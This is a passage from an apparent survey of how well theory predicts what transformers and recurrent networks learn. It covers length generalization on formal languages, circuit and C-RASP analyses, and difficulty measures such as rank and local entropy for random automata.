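Board games are a useful case between artificial sources and text. In chess or Othello, the current position determines which moves can follow, so it serves as the belief state, and anyone can work it out from the rules. Shai and colleagues point to earlier studies that found the Othello board in the activations of transformers trained only on lists of moves. Even here the full belief geometry would be too large for the residual stream, so the theory explains why the activations should represent the board but does not predict how.

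For ordinary text, researchers would have to estimate the belief states from samples. Ehrlich and colleagues describe finding belief states without already knowing the true ones as the pivotal next step. Until someone can do this, researchers have good theoretical reason to expect some belief geometry in a language model, but they can't use the theory to predict its shape before training.

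## Formal-language experiments on generalization to longer inputs

Belief states help predict what a model represents, but not whether it can handle longer inputs than it saw in training. Researchers mostly study that question with formal languages, because a formal rule defines the right answer for inputs of any length. They train networks on short strings, test them on long ones, and check whether a ranking of the rules, made without looking at the networks, separates the successes from the failures.

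### 20,910 models on fifteen tasks

Delétang and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, using the Chomsky hierarchy to rank the tasks. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks: four regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. In each task, the network reads one string and has to output another. A task's level in the hierarchy depends on the simplest machine that could do the conversion. For example, string reversal can take any string of a's and b's as input, so the set of inputs is regular, but reversing a string requires a stack.

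The researchers compared five architectures. The simplest was a plain recurrent network (RNN), whose only memory is its running summary of the input. An LSTM is an RNN with extra memory cells that can keep a count. The Stack-RNN adds a stack to an RNN and the Tape-RNN adds a tape, and both networks learn when to write to this memory. The fifth was the transformer, which the researchers tested with five options for encoding positions, including none.

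Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500. The researchers generated new training strings continually, so no network ran out of data. A network's score was the percentage of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test strings. They trained each architecture from ten random starting points, kept the best score, and counted 90% or more as a success. The best score shows whether an architecture can learn a task, but not how often it does. The table gives the number of successes at each level.

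| Architecture | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stack-RNN | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tape-RNN | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Delétang and colleagues claim that grouping tasks by the hierarchy lets us predict whether certain architectures will generalize. This is mostly right for the RNN, Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN, and some of the exceptions have plausible explanations. Binary multiplication, for example, takes more steps than any of these networks has available. The networks' internal workings also often matched those of the expected machines. On string reversal, the Stack-RNN pushed symbols onto its stack until the input ended and then took them off.

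The hierarchy barely predicted which tasks transformers would pass. They failed three of the four regular tasks, including Parity Check, in which the model must decide whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. Their best score on it was 52.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The only tasks they passed were Even Pairs, a regular task that only requires comparing the first and last symbols, and Bucket Sort, a context-sensitive task on which they scored 91.9%.

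Earlier theory had suggested that transformers would not fit the hierarchy. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) describes proofs about networks with limited precision and computing time. In the limit of very large weights, simple recurrent networks recognise exactly the regular languages and LSTMs recognise some counting languages, but transformers can't recognise every regular language.

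Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail because their position encodings take unfamiliar values beyond the training length. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer without position encodings failed Parity Check too.

### Parity and majority

A machine needs only two states to compute the parity of the 1s in a string, "even so far" and "odd so far", and it switches between them at each 1. On the string 1101001, the state after each symbol is odd, even, even, odd, odd, odd, even. A recurrent network that has learned this update can apply it once per symbol, however long the string is.

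A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once. A six-layer transformer gets six rounds of computation whether the string has 40 symbols or 500, so it can't go through the symbols one at a time. The natural alternative is to count the 1s and then check whether the count is even. An attention head that gives every position equal weight outputs the average, which is the share of 1s, $k/n$. The later parts of the network would then have to compute

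$$f(k/n) = k \bmod 2$$

The answer flips from each value of $k/n$ to the next. Neighbouring values are 0.025 apart in a string of 40 symbols but only 0.002 apart in a string of 500, where the answer flips 500 times as $k/n$ goes from 0 to 1. There is no reason to expect a network that has learned the right pattern for 40 symbols to get the finer pattern right.

The majority task asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s. The rule is $k/n > 1/2$, so the same threshold works at every length. But majority is not a regular language, because a machine that reads one symbol at a time has to track the difference between the number of 1s and 0s, which can grow without limit. The hierarchy therefore ranks majority as harder than parity, which is the wrong order for a transformer.

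Bucket Sort resembles majority because the output depends only on how many times each symbol appears, so a network can find each output symbol by comparing counts. For example, the thirtieth output symbol is a 2 if fewer than thirty input symbols are below 2 and at least thirty are 2 or below.

Parity is easy for a recurrent network and hard for a transformer, although the data are the same. No measure of the data alone can predict both results, so later researchers looked for rankings specific to transformers.

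### Circuit classes

One candidate comes from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so fixed-depth circuits are a natural model of transformers with a fixed number of layers. The class AC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The larger class TC0 also allows majority gates.

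*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier proofs that standard transformers can only solve problems in TC0 unless they write out intermediate steps. We can therefore predict that, without those steps, no amount of training data will make a standard transformer solve a problem outside TC0 at every length.

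A standard example is the $S_5$ task, which is to track the order of five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. The task is regular because there are only 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can do it. Yet complexity theorists believe that it lies outside TC0. A network could do the task if its number of layers could grow slowly with the length of the input. It could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes nine rounds for 512 rearrangements.

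The forecast for $S_5$ has held up so far. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, trained ordinary transformers with up to seven billion weights on sequences of up to 16 moves. On sequences of 256 moves, the models' average accuracy was between 18% and 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Membership in TC0 is much less informative. Parity and majority are both in TC0, so membership in it can't explain why transformers generalize on one and not the other. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) makes the same point about a wider set of tasks, which are all in TC0 but vary substantially in length generalization. AC0 contains neither parity nor majority, so it doesn't separate them either.

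### Short programs for transformers

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, sorted tasks by whether a transformer could run a simple program that solves them. They started from RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of transformer layers. RASP has no loops, because a transformer can't repeat a layer as often as the input requires. They removed operations they expected transformers to have trouble learning, and called the result RASP-L. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't divide a position by two.

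One conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if two conditions hold. A short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

Researchers tested transformers on seven tasks and could write short programs for four of them: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized well on all four. Those trained to count on sequences of at least 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 150.

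The researchers found no short program for addition, parity, or copying a string with repeated symbols, and transformers generalized poorly on all three. For addition and parity, the transformers did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training. An induction head is enough to copy a string of unique symbols, but not one with repeated symbols, because a repeated symbol may have several earlier occurrences with different continuations.

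Seven tasks make a small test, and failing to write a program doesn't prove that none exists. Changing the format of a task gives more persuasive evidence. If the model writes the digits of a sum from right to left, it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written, and the RASP-L program becomes much shorter. Zhou and colleagues also labelled the digits so that the model could find matching ones. With both changes, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, while models that used the same labels but wrote the digits in the usual order did not.

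### Counting programs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced the conjecture with a precise theory. It uses a language called C-RASP, whose programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them. A program for majority needs two counts and one comparison:

$$\text{ones} = \#\{j \le n : x_j = 1\}, \qquad \text{zeros} = \#\{j \le n : x_j = 0\}, \qquad \text{accept if ones} > \text{zeros}$$

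A C-RASP program can also recognize correctly nested round brackets. It counts the opening brackets, the closing brackets, and the positions at which more brackets have closed than opened. It accepts the string if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero. A transformer trained on bracket strings of up to forty symbols could therefore learn a rule that also works for strings of two hundred. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with some information about positions.

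They also proved that an idealized learner generalizes on any task with a C-RASP program. For each length $n$, this learner chooses a transformer that is correct on every input up to length $n/2$ and has a near-minimal complexity penalty. Once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length $n$. The proof works because the penalty leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms, and every wrong one eventually makes a mistake on a training input. Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it directly.

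Another of their theorems connects this work to the information measures. When a transformer covered by the guarantee reads an input of length $2N$, everything it uses from the first half while processing the second must fit in a message of about $c \log N$ bits, where $c$ is a constant. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ bits requires all $N$ of them, so the theorem rules this out.

So no such transformer can predict a source optimally at every length if the source's predictive information grows faster than logarithmically, as Bialek and colleagues suspect it does for English. A source can also be hard when its predictive information grows slowly. Parity, for example, requires only one bit from the first half of the string, but it has no C-RASP program.

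Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, training transformers on lengths up to 50 and testing them on lengths from 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. The match between theory and results is impressive, but many of the tasks came from earlier studies with known results, and the researchers chose the training settings partly by performance on inputs of up to 100 symbols, twice the maximum training length.

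One of the four failures is on the language of strings whose last non-blank symbol is a b. A two-state machine can recognise this language, but the last non-blank symbol may be arbitrarily far back, and counting symbols doesn't show which came last. The table compares the rankings on this task and three others for transformers that don't write out intermediate steps.

| Task | Chomsky level | In AC0? | In TC0? | In C-RASP? | Do transformers generalize? |
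|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | No | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Context-free | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last non-blank symbol | Regular | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tracking five objects ($S_5$) | Regular | No | Probably not | No | No |

### A test on 125 regular languages

Until 2026, researchers had to find a C-RASP program for each language by hand or prove that it had none. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language has such a program. The algorithm needs only the language's rule, so researchers can predict before training a network whether it will generalize to longer inputs.

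Their theory can distinguish languages that look almost the same, such as strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers generalized very differently on these two languages. To make the models track the whole string, the researchers removed the position encodings and put a separator after every symbol, so that the models couldn't just read off the latest symbol.

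In the language with aabb, a string can have one more a than b in two situations. After a single a, either symbol may follow, but after aab, only a b may follow. Reading ba leads to the first situation and reading baab leads to the second, whatever state the machine was in before. The model therefore has to track which of these two sequences came last, which is the same difficulty as with the last non-blank symbol.

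The language with bbaa has a similar ambiguity when the string has one more b than a, but counting resolves it. Let $d$ be the number of times so far, including now, that the string has had one more b than a, and let $e$ be the number of times it has had two more. Then $d = 2e + 1$ after the first b of a block, and $d = 2e$ after bba.

Yang and colleagues tested 125 languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths. On the others, it usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols.

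The successes are best cases. For each language, the researchers chose the model size and settings that did best on the longest test strings. They then trained from up to 1,000 random starting points until five models were perfect at the training lengths, and their main results show the best of the five. C-RASP therefore predicts whether a transformer can generalize under favourable conditions, but not whether a particular run will. The failures are more convincing because even this selection didn't produce a model that generalized.

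### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer that writes intermediate steps can read them back, so it is not limited to a fixed number of rounds. Earlier proofs show that, with enough steps, some setting of a transformer's weights can carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues asked how much of this power remains if the model must also generalize to longer inputs. They proved that if the written steps use a fixed set of symbols and follow a C-RASP program, the model can still only solve problems in TC0. Writing out steps may therefore let a transformer solve $S_5$ at the lengths it trained on but not at much longer ones.

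Within TC0, success depends on how the model writes its steps. For parity, Kraus and colleagues constructed a format that needs only counting. The model alternates between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input, and the last word is the answer. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". Transformers trained with this format on lengths up to 30 generalized to length 60, but those trained with a more ordinary format did not.

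Going beyond TC0 requires a set of symbols that grows with the input. Kraus and colleagues gave each position a unique label and had the model record a value only when it changed, along with the old value. They proved that C-RASP programs extended to use such labels can simulate any computer program. In experiments on $S_5$, labels alone let transformers generalize to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further.

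### Repeating layers

A transformer can also get more rounds by reusing the same layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained transformers to adjust the number of repetitions to the problem, and these models generalized to longer inputs better than the alternatives it compared.

Wang and colleagues applied this to $S_5$. They trained a language model with half a billion weights to repeat its middle eight layers and, after each repetition, predict the order of the objects after one more swap. They kept the size of the activations constant so that errors of scale would not build up. After training on sequences of at most 32 swaps, the model got all five objects right in 95.5% of sequences of 512 swaps, averaged over six runs. The same model trained to write out every step scored 0.8%, about the same as guessing one of the 120 orders.

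The result depended heavily on the training targets. In a related test with sequences 16 times the training length, models that had to give the final answer after every repetition scored about 21%, close to chance. However, Wang and colleagues trained a model to match its own answers on shorter versions of each problem, and it scored 85% without labels for the intermediate steps. Larger models were less reliable. Across three runs of a model with seven billion weights, the best score was 100%, but the average was 80.7%.

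Correct answers on long inputs don't always mean that a model has learned the intended algorithm, although Delétang and colleagues regard them as strong evidence of it. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two types of looped transformer on tasks such as following a chain of relations between entities. When they replaced the model's stored intermediate entity with one from another example, the model usually continued the chain from the new entity, even beyond the training length. This is good evidence that the model was following the chain step by step. But in some other cases, the models answered longer inputs correctly by using shortcuts, without representing every intermediate result.

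### What gradient descent finds

An architecture can express a task if some setting of its weights performs it, but gradient descent may never find that setting. For example, theorists have worked out weights that would let LSTMs count without limit. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) describes an earlier experiment on strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. LSTMs trained on up to 100 of each began accepting incorrect strings at 256. The paper also cites a study of simpler recurrent networks in which the weights for perfect counting were not an optimum of the standard loss functions, so even perfect optimisation would lead away from the right algorithm.

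The same gap affects predictions based on RASP programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations, so it may not easily learn a task even if a short program solves it.

A simplified version of parity shows how far apart the two can be. If the input never contains more than $2k$ 1s, a C-RASP program can list every acceptable count:

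$$\text{ones} = 0 \ \text{ or }\ \text{ones} = 2 \ \text{ or }\ \dots \ \text{ or }\ \text{ones} = 2k$$

Because this program exists for any $k$, the original theory predicts that transformers will eventually generalize. In experiments, they fail even when the limit is only about 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this failure by the length of the program, which grows in proportion to $k$. The paper proves that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's length, so parity with a limit could need a number exponential in $k$. Checking whether a string has more than $k$ ones takes a much shorter program, because it only has to store the number $k$, and transformers generalize almost perfectly on that task. An upper bound can't prove that parity needs so many examples, but the experiments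 fit this explanation.

The theorem covers only two restricted versions of C-RASP. For the full language, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that no computable formula can give a sufficient training length from the size of the program. A C-RASP program therefore shows that generalization is possible in the long run, but there is no general way to calculate how long the training examples must be.

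Generalization also depends on which examples are in the training data. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained to count didn't generalize at all when every training sequence had the same length. In their addition experiments, models that wrote digits in the usual order failed on long carries when trained on randomly drawn numbers, because such numbers rarely produce long carries. The models generalized when the training data included carries of every length equally often. The rule for addition was the same in both datasets, so any ranking based only on the rule would have given the same prediction for both.

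## Comparisons of many artificial languages by how hard they are to learn

Experiments on longer inputs mostly sort languages by whether a transformer can handle them. Other researchers measure how much harder one language is than another. They generate hundreds or thousands of random languages, train models on each, and use regression to find which properties best account for the differences in the models' error. The random languages in these studies are all regular, so the Chomsky hierarchy puts them on the same level and can't explain any of the differences.

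Most of the languages come from probabilistic finite-state automata. These work like the epsilon-machines of the Golden Mean and Even sources, except that each state also has some probability of ending the string.

### Measuring error against the true probabilities

Raw loss is misleading when the languages differ in randomness. A loss of 0.75 bits per symbol on the Even source looks better than a loss of 1 bit on a fair coin, but only the coin's model is perfect. Researchers therefore subtract the entropy of the language from the loss, which gives the KL divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

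$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

Here $H(p,q)$ is the model's expected loss on strings from the language. For an automaton, researchers can calculate $H(p)$ exactly, so they only have to estimate the loss on fresh strings.

Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* that KL divergence is also a better measure than accuracy, which Delétang and colleagues used. Suppose the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.6. A model that gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and a model that gives it 0.99 both predict 1 every time, so they are equally accurate. But the second model has learned the wrong distribution, so its KL divergence is high.

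### Rank and string length in 2,100 automata

Borenstein and colleagues generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They sampled 20,000 strings from each automaton and trained about 15,000 LSTMs and 15,000 transformers of various sizes on these strings. Their regression included the numbers of states, symbols and transitions, the entropy, the average string length, and a property called rank.

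Rank comes from the way a network produces its predictions. The network multiplies its final hidden state, a short list of numbers, by a matrix to get a score for each possible next symbol, then converts the scores to probabilities. The rank of an automaton is the number of independent patterns needed to build the scores for all its states.

As an example, take an automaton with three states and three symbols, and ignore the end of the string. Let each symbol's probability be proportional to 2 raised to the power of its score:

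| State | Scores for a, b, c | Probabilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 |
| 2 | 2, 0, −2 | 16/21, 4/21, 1/21 |
| 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |

Every row of scores is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the rank is 1, and a network can produce all three distributions from a single number. If we change the scores of state 3 to (0, 1, 0), its probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These scores are not a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so the rank rises to 2, although the number of states, symbols and transitions stays the same. Borenstein and colleagues prove that a network needs a hidden state of at least $R$ numbers to match an automaton of rank $R$ exactly.

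The table gives their regression coefficients. Each is the change in KL divergence associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that property, with the others held fixed.

| Property | LSTMs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4.10 | 2.99 |
| Expected string length | 3.21 | 11.70 |
| Number of states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Number of symbols | 0.22 | 2.10 |
| Number of transitions | 0.23 | 0.64 |
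| Largest possible rank | −0.15 | −1.36 |
| Entropy | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| Size of the model's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

Rank and string length had the largest positive coefficients for both architectures. For LSTMs, the coefficients for symbols, transitions and largest possible rank were not statistically significant.

The result for string length is less informative than it looks, because Borenstein and colleagues calculated the KL divergence for whole strings, so it adds up over symbols. If a model has a divergence of 0.1 bits per symbol, the total is 1 bit for strings of 10 symbols and 4 bits for strings of 40, even though the model has learned both languages equally well. Entropy is also a total for the whole string and tends to rise with length, so the two properties' large coefficients for transformers, 11.70 and −7.89, partly cancel out.

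The result for rank is more convincing, especially because a theorem predicted it. But the theorem also guarantees part of the effect, since some models had hidden states smaller than the rank of the language. The models were also trained for only two passes through the data, with no tuning for individual languages, which probably hurt the transformers more.

Of the properties in the table, the number of states is the closest to statistical complexity. In an automaton with no redundant states, each state corresponds to a causal state, and the statistical complexity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states. The number of states has a small coefficient for both architectures once rank is held fixed. So the number of situations a model has to distinguish seems to matter less than how many numbers it needs to describe the predictions in all of them.

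### Sources with the same memory and different rules

In an n-gram source, the next symbol depends only on the previous $n-1$ symbols, called the history. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (Svete, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024) compared two main kinds. In the first, each history has its own arbitrary probabilities for the next symbol. In the second, a formula whose parameters are shared between histories gives the probabilities, so similar histories tend to have similar continuations.

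With $n = 6$ and eight symbols, both kinds of source have $8^5 = 32{,}768$ possible histories. The transformers' average KL divergence was 67.1 on the arbitrary sources but only 4.6 on those with shared parameters. Classical methods that count how often each symbol follows each history scored 3.0 and 2.4, respectively. Counting worked poorly when there were too many histories to observe. On sources with shared parameters, 256 symbols and $n = 12$, the best counting method scored 89.9 and transformers 34.0.

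Statistical complexity would hardly separate arbitrary sources from sources with shared parameters, because both generally require a predictor to store the same five symbols. But the rule for an arbitrary source is a table with 32,768 rows, while the rule for a source with shared parameters is only a formula. The length of the rule is closer to what epiplexity measures, though Svete and colleagues didn't calculate epiplexity.

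The regression explained about two thirds of the variation in KL divergence. The strongest predictor was whether symbols shared their parameters fully (coefficient −1.28), followed by $n$ (0.63), the number of symbols (0.28) and the rank (0.17). Higher-entropy sources were again easier to fit, but here the coefficient was only −0.05.

To explain why randomness makes a source easier to learn, Borenstein and colleagues suggest that a very random source is trivial to imitate, while a less random one has more hidden structure to learn.

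### Two sources with equal entropy rates

In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) use a measure they call m-local entropy. Unlike the total randomness of a source, it shows how far back a predictor must look. For a stationary source, m-local entropy is the same as Crutchfield and Feldman's $h(m)$, the average uncertainty about a symbol given only the $m-1$ symbols before it.

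It can differ between two sources that have the same entropy rate. The first source writes the result of every fair coin toss twice, so the tosses 0, 1, 1, 0 become 00111100. The second runs two copies of the first and takes a symbol from each in turn. If the copies produce 0011 and 1100, the result is 01011010. Both sources use one toss for every two symbols, so both have an entropy rate of 0.5 bits per symbol.

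Suppose an observer sees one symbol and doesn't know whether it is the first or second of its pair. In the first source, the next symbol is a repeat half the time and a new toss the other half, so it matches the observed symbol with probability 3/4, and the uncertainty is 0.811 bits. In the second source, the previous symbol always comes from the other copy, so it doesn't help predict the next one and the uncertainty stays at 1 bit. The observer has to look back two symbols to reduce it to 0.811 bits.

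| Measure (bits) | Repeated tosses | Two interleaved copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1-local entropy | 1 | 1 |
| 2-local entropy | 0.811 | 1 |
| 3-local entropy | 0.689 | 0.811 |
| Entropy rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excess entropy | 1.5 | 3 |
| Statistical complexity | 1.5 | 3 |

Interleaving doubles the excess entropy, which is the sum of the gaps between the local entropies and the entropy rate. If two sources have equal entropy rates, the one with higher $m$-local entropy at every $m$ also has more excess entropy. Studies of local entropy therefore provide indirect evidence about excess entropy, which is an older measure.

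### Shuffled English and 225 automata

Someya and colleagues first tested local entropy on about 200,000 English sentences. They made 123 altered versions of this text by reversing each sentence, moving the even-numbered words to the front or back, or shuffling words by fixed rules. Every alteration can be undone exactly, so all versions have the same total entropy, and the researchers could compare the models' losses directly.

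Reversal raised the 4-local entropy only slightly, from 2.92 to 2.98. Shuffling within windows of three to seven words raised it to between 3.68 and 4.03, and shuffling whole sentences raised it to 4.60. The 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss for both LSTMs and transformers.

That figure somewhat overstates the evidence. 120 of the 124 texts are shuffles that differ only in window size or in the random choice of rule, so the result comes from about ten kinds of text. The researchers also estimated local entropy using n-gram models fitted and scored on the same text, which probably makes the values too low.

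The shuffles also change more than locality. In the whole-sentence version, each sentence length has its own shuffling rule, and a model that reads from left to right doesn't know the length until the end. An observer with unlimited computation could still predict the text as well as ordinary English, but a real model has more rules to learn and a harder calculation to do. This is consistent with the 2025 review *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, which reports that models often learn altered languages as easily as real ones, and that random shuffles are among the difficult cases.

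The second experiment used 225 random automata in nine groups of 25, with the same numbers of states and symbols within each group. This time Someya and colleagues divided the KL divergence by string length, which avoids the problem in the earlier study. The correlation between 3-local entropy and KL divergence within each group ranged from 0.37 to 0.86 for transformers (median 0.74) and from 0.12 to 0.70 for LSTMs (median 0.40). In a group of 25, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.4 about one time in twenty, so the evidence for LSTMs is weak in roughly half the groups.

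These automata did not all have the same entropy rate. Subtracting the entropy from the loss makes the errors comparable, but local entropy still mixes true randomness with structure outside the window. A sequence of fair coin flips, for example, has the highest possible local entropy for a binary source but is trivial to learn. The gap between local entropy and entropy rate would probably be a better predictor, and would also explain why higher total entropy can make a language easier to learn while higher local entropy makes it harder.

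### Slower learning with the same final loss

In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) used interleaving to isolate the effect of distance. Their basic streams consist of three-symbol groups in which the first symbol is random and determines the other two. They interleaved two to nine of these streams and, for comparison, joined the same streams end to end. When nine streams are interleaved, the previous eight symbols give no information about the next one.

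The 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, learned all of the languages, with a final loss always within 1% of the theoretical minimum. It took longer to learn the interleaved languages, and the delay generally grew with the number of streams. On these languages, the loss also stayed at the level of random guessing for long periods, which never happened with the joined versions.

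This disagrees with Someya and colleagues, who found differences in final loss. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the English text gave models more practice with short dependencies because it contained many more of them than long ones. The amount of data may also matter. The interleaved languages have a few simple rules and about 80 million training tokens, while the English text is far more complicated and has only about 5 million. A model that learns slowly may run out of useful examples before it has learned everything.

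The delay may also depend on the training task. McInnerney and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing symbols using the text on both sides, and it learned the interleaved languages about as quickly as the joined ones. DeBERTa differs from the model that showed the delay in other ways, including how it encodes positions, so the training task may not be the cause. Either way, local entropy is unlikely to predict difficulty for every kind of transformer.

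### Simple statistics first

Other research on the order of learning helps explain the delay. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first use averages and pairwise correlations, and only later relationships among three or more pixels. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, extended the idea to text by proving that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent statistics for tokens. A token indicator is 1 when a given token appears at a given position and 0 otherwise, so its average is that token's frequency, and the average product of two indicators is the frequency of the pair.

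They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They generated artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. The models' loss on this text fell early in training, then rose as they began to predict structure that the text didn't contain. Later it fell again, because the models learned to infer from context what kind of text they were given.

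On the repeated coin tosses, a model can therefore reduce its loss from 1 bit to 0.811 bits by learning how often each symbol follows another. On the interleaved version, those frequencies are all equal, so we expect the loss to stay at 1 bit until the model learns how each symbol depends on the one two places back. This plateau resembles the long periods of guessing that McInnerney and colleagues saw.

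However, the number of symbols in a pattern is different from the distance between them. Both coin sources depend on pairs, and interleaving only moves the members of a pair further apart. A bias towards patterns with few symbols alone would not explain why interleaving slows learning, so models must also have some bias towards nearby symbols.

*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks learn common patterns first, and that these patterns happen to be simple in real data. The interleaved languages are some evidence that this isn't the complete explanation, because GPT-2 learns each dependency more slowly in them than in the joined version, even though the dependency is equally common in both.

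### Statistical complexity as an untested predictor

No published study appears to have entered statistical complexity or excess entropy directly into a regression of this kind. The closest work uses epsilon-machines to set a standard of performance. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed*, calculated the lowest possible error rate for guessing the next symbol. An ideal predictor guesses the likelier symbol in each causal state, so its error rate on a binary source is

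$$P_{\min} = \sum_i \pi_i \min\{p(0\mid i),\, p(1\mid i)\}$$

For the Golden Mean source, this is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, since the predictor is wrong half the time in state F and never in state M.

LSTMs tested on 100 random machines with about 240 causal states each typically made about 50% more errors than the ideal predictor. This shows how far the networks were from the optimum, but not which property of the machines caused the difficulty, because the researchers did not compare the errors with each machine's statistical complexity. Random sampling would also make such a comparison difficult. As random machines get larger, their entropy rates and lowest possible error rates cluster around the same values, so there is less variation to explain.

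Marzen and colleagues also studied a source with infinite excess entropy. An ideal predictor with unlimited memory makes about one error in 10,000 symbols, but any predictor that sees only the last five symbols makes at least one in 50. The gap depends on how much predictive information lies further back than those five symbols, which the total excess entropy doesn't determine.

The interleaved languages probably come closest to testing the classical measures directly. Interleaving more streams forces a predictor to remember more, while the entropy per symbol stays almost constant. With more streams, GPT-2 took longer to learn but reached the same loss. This suggests that statistical complexity and excess entropy could help predict when a model learns a source, but would predict its final error poorly when data are plentiful. Interleaving also puts related symbols farther apart, so the slower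 learning may come from that distance rather than from the extra memory required.

Entropy rate has done worse as a measure of difficulty. It sets the minimum loss, but in both regressions that included it, higher entropy was associated with a smaller error above that minimum. Lempel-Ziv complexity estimates the entropy rate, so it would presumably have the same problem.

The success of rank suggests replacing statistical complexity with a count of dimensions. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to do so. It studies sources for which a short list of numbers summarises everything in the past that is relevant to the future, and derives guarantees that its two-stage learning method converges faster when the list is shorter. Although Mess3 has infinite statistical complexity, it is simple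 by this standard because two numbers describe any belief about it. Nobody has shown that the guarantees hold for a transformer trained in the usual way.

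## Transfer experiments with synthetic data

Experiments with random automata and interleaved languages measure how hard a source is to learn, but developers also want to know how much training on a source helps a model with other tasks. In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model on an artificial source and then test it on an unrelated task, such as chess or English text. If the complexity of the source predicts the result, it can help predict abilities that the source itself never tests.

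### One cellular automaton per model

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) trained separate copies of a modified GPT-2 on elementary cellular automata, one rule per copy. Only 88 of the 256 rules are distinct if we treat mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 as the same rule. For each training example, the researchers started from a random row, ran the rule for 1,000 steps and cut out a window of 100 cells by 60 steps. The model read one row at a time and predicted either the next row or the row five steps ahead.

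They then froze every layer except the input and output layers, which they retrained for each new task. Any difference between the models therefore had to come from the frozen layers. In the easy reasoning task, squares on a grid changed colour in a fixed order and the model predicted the next grid. In the hard one, shapes changed colour, rotated and moved all at once. The chess task was to predict the next move in games between strong players. They also tested Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps.

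Nearly all the models eventually mastered the reasoning tasks, so final accuracy could not distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues instead compared them by efficiency, which is 1 divided by the number of epochs (rounds of training) a model needed to reach 80% accuracy. A model that took 50 epochs scored 0.02. For Nim, which was much harder, they lowered the threshold to 20%, and for chess they used final accuracy.

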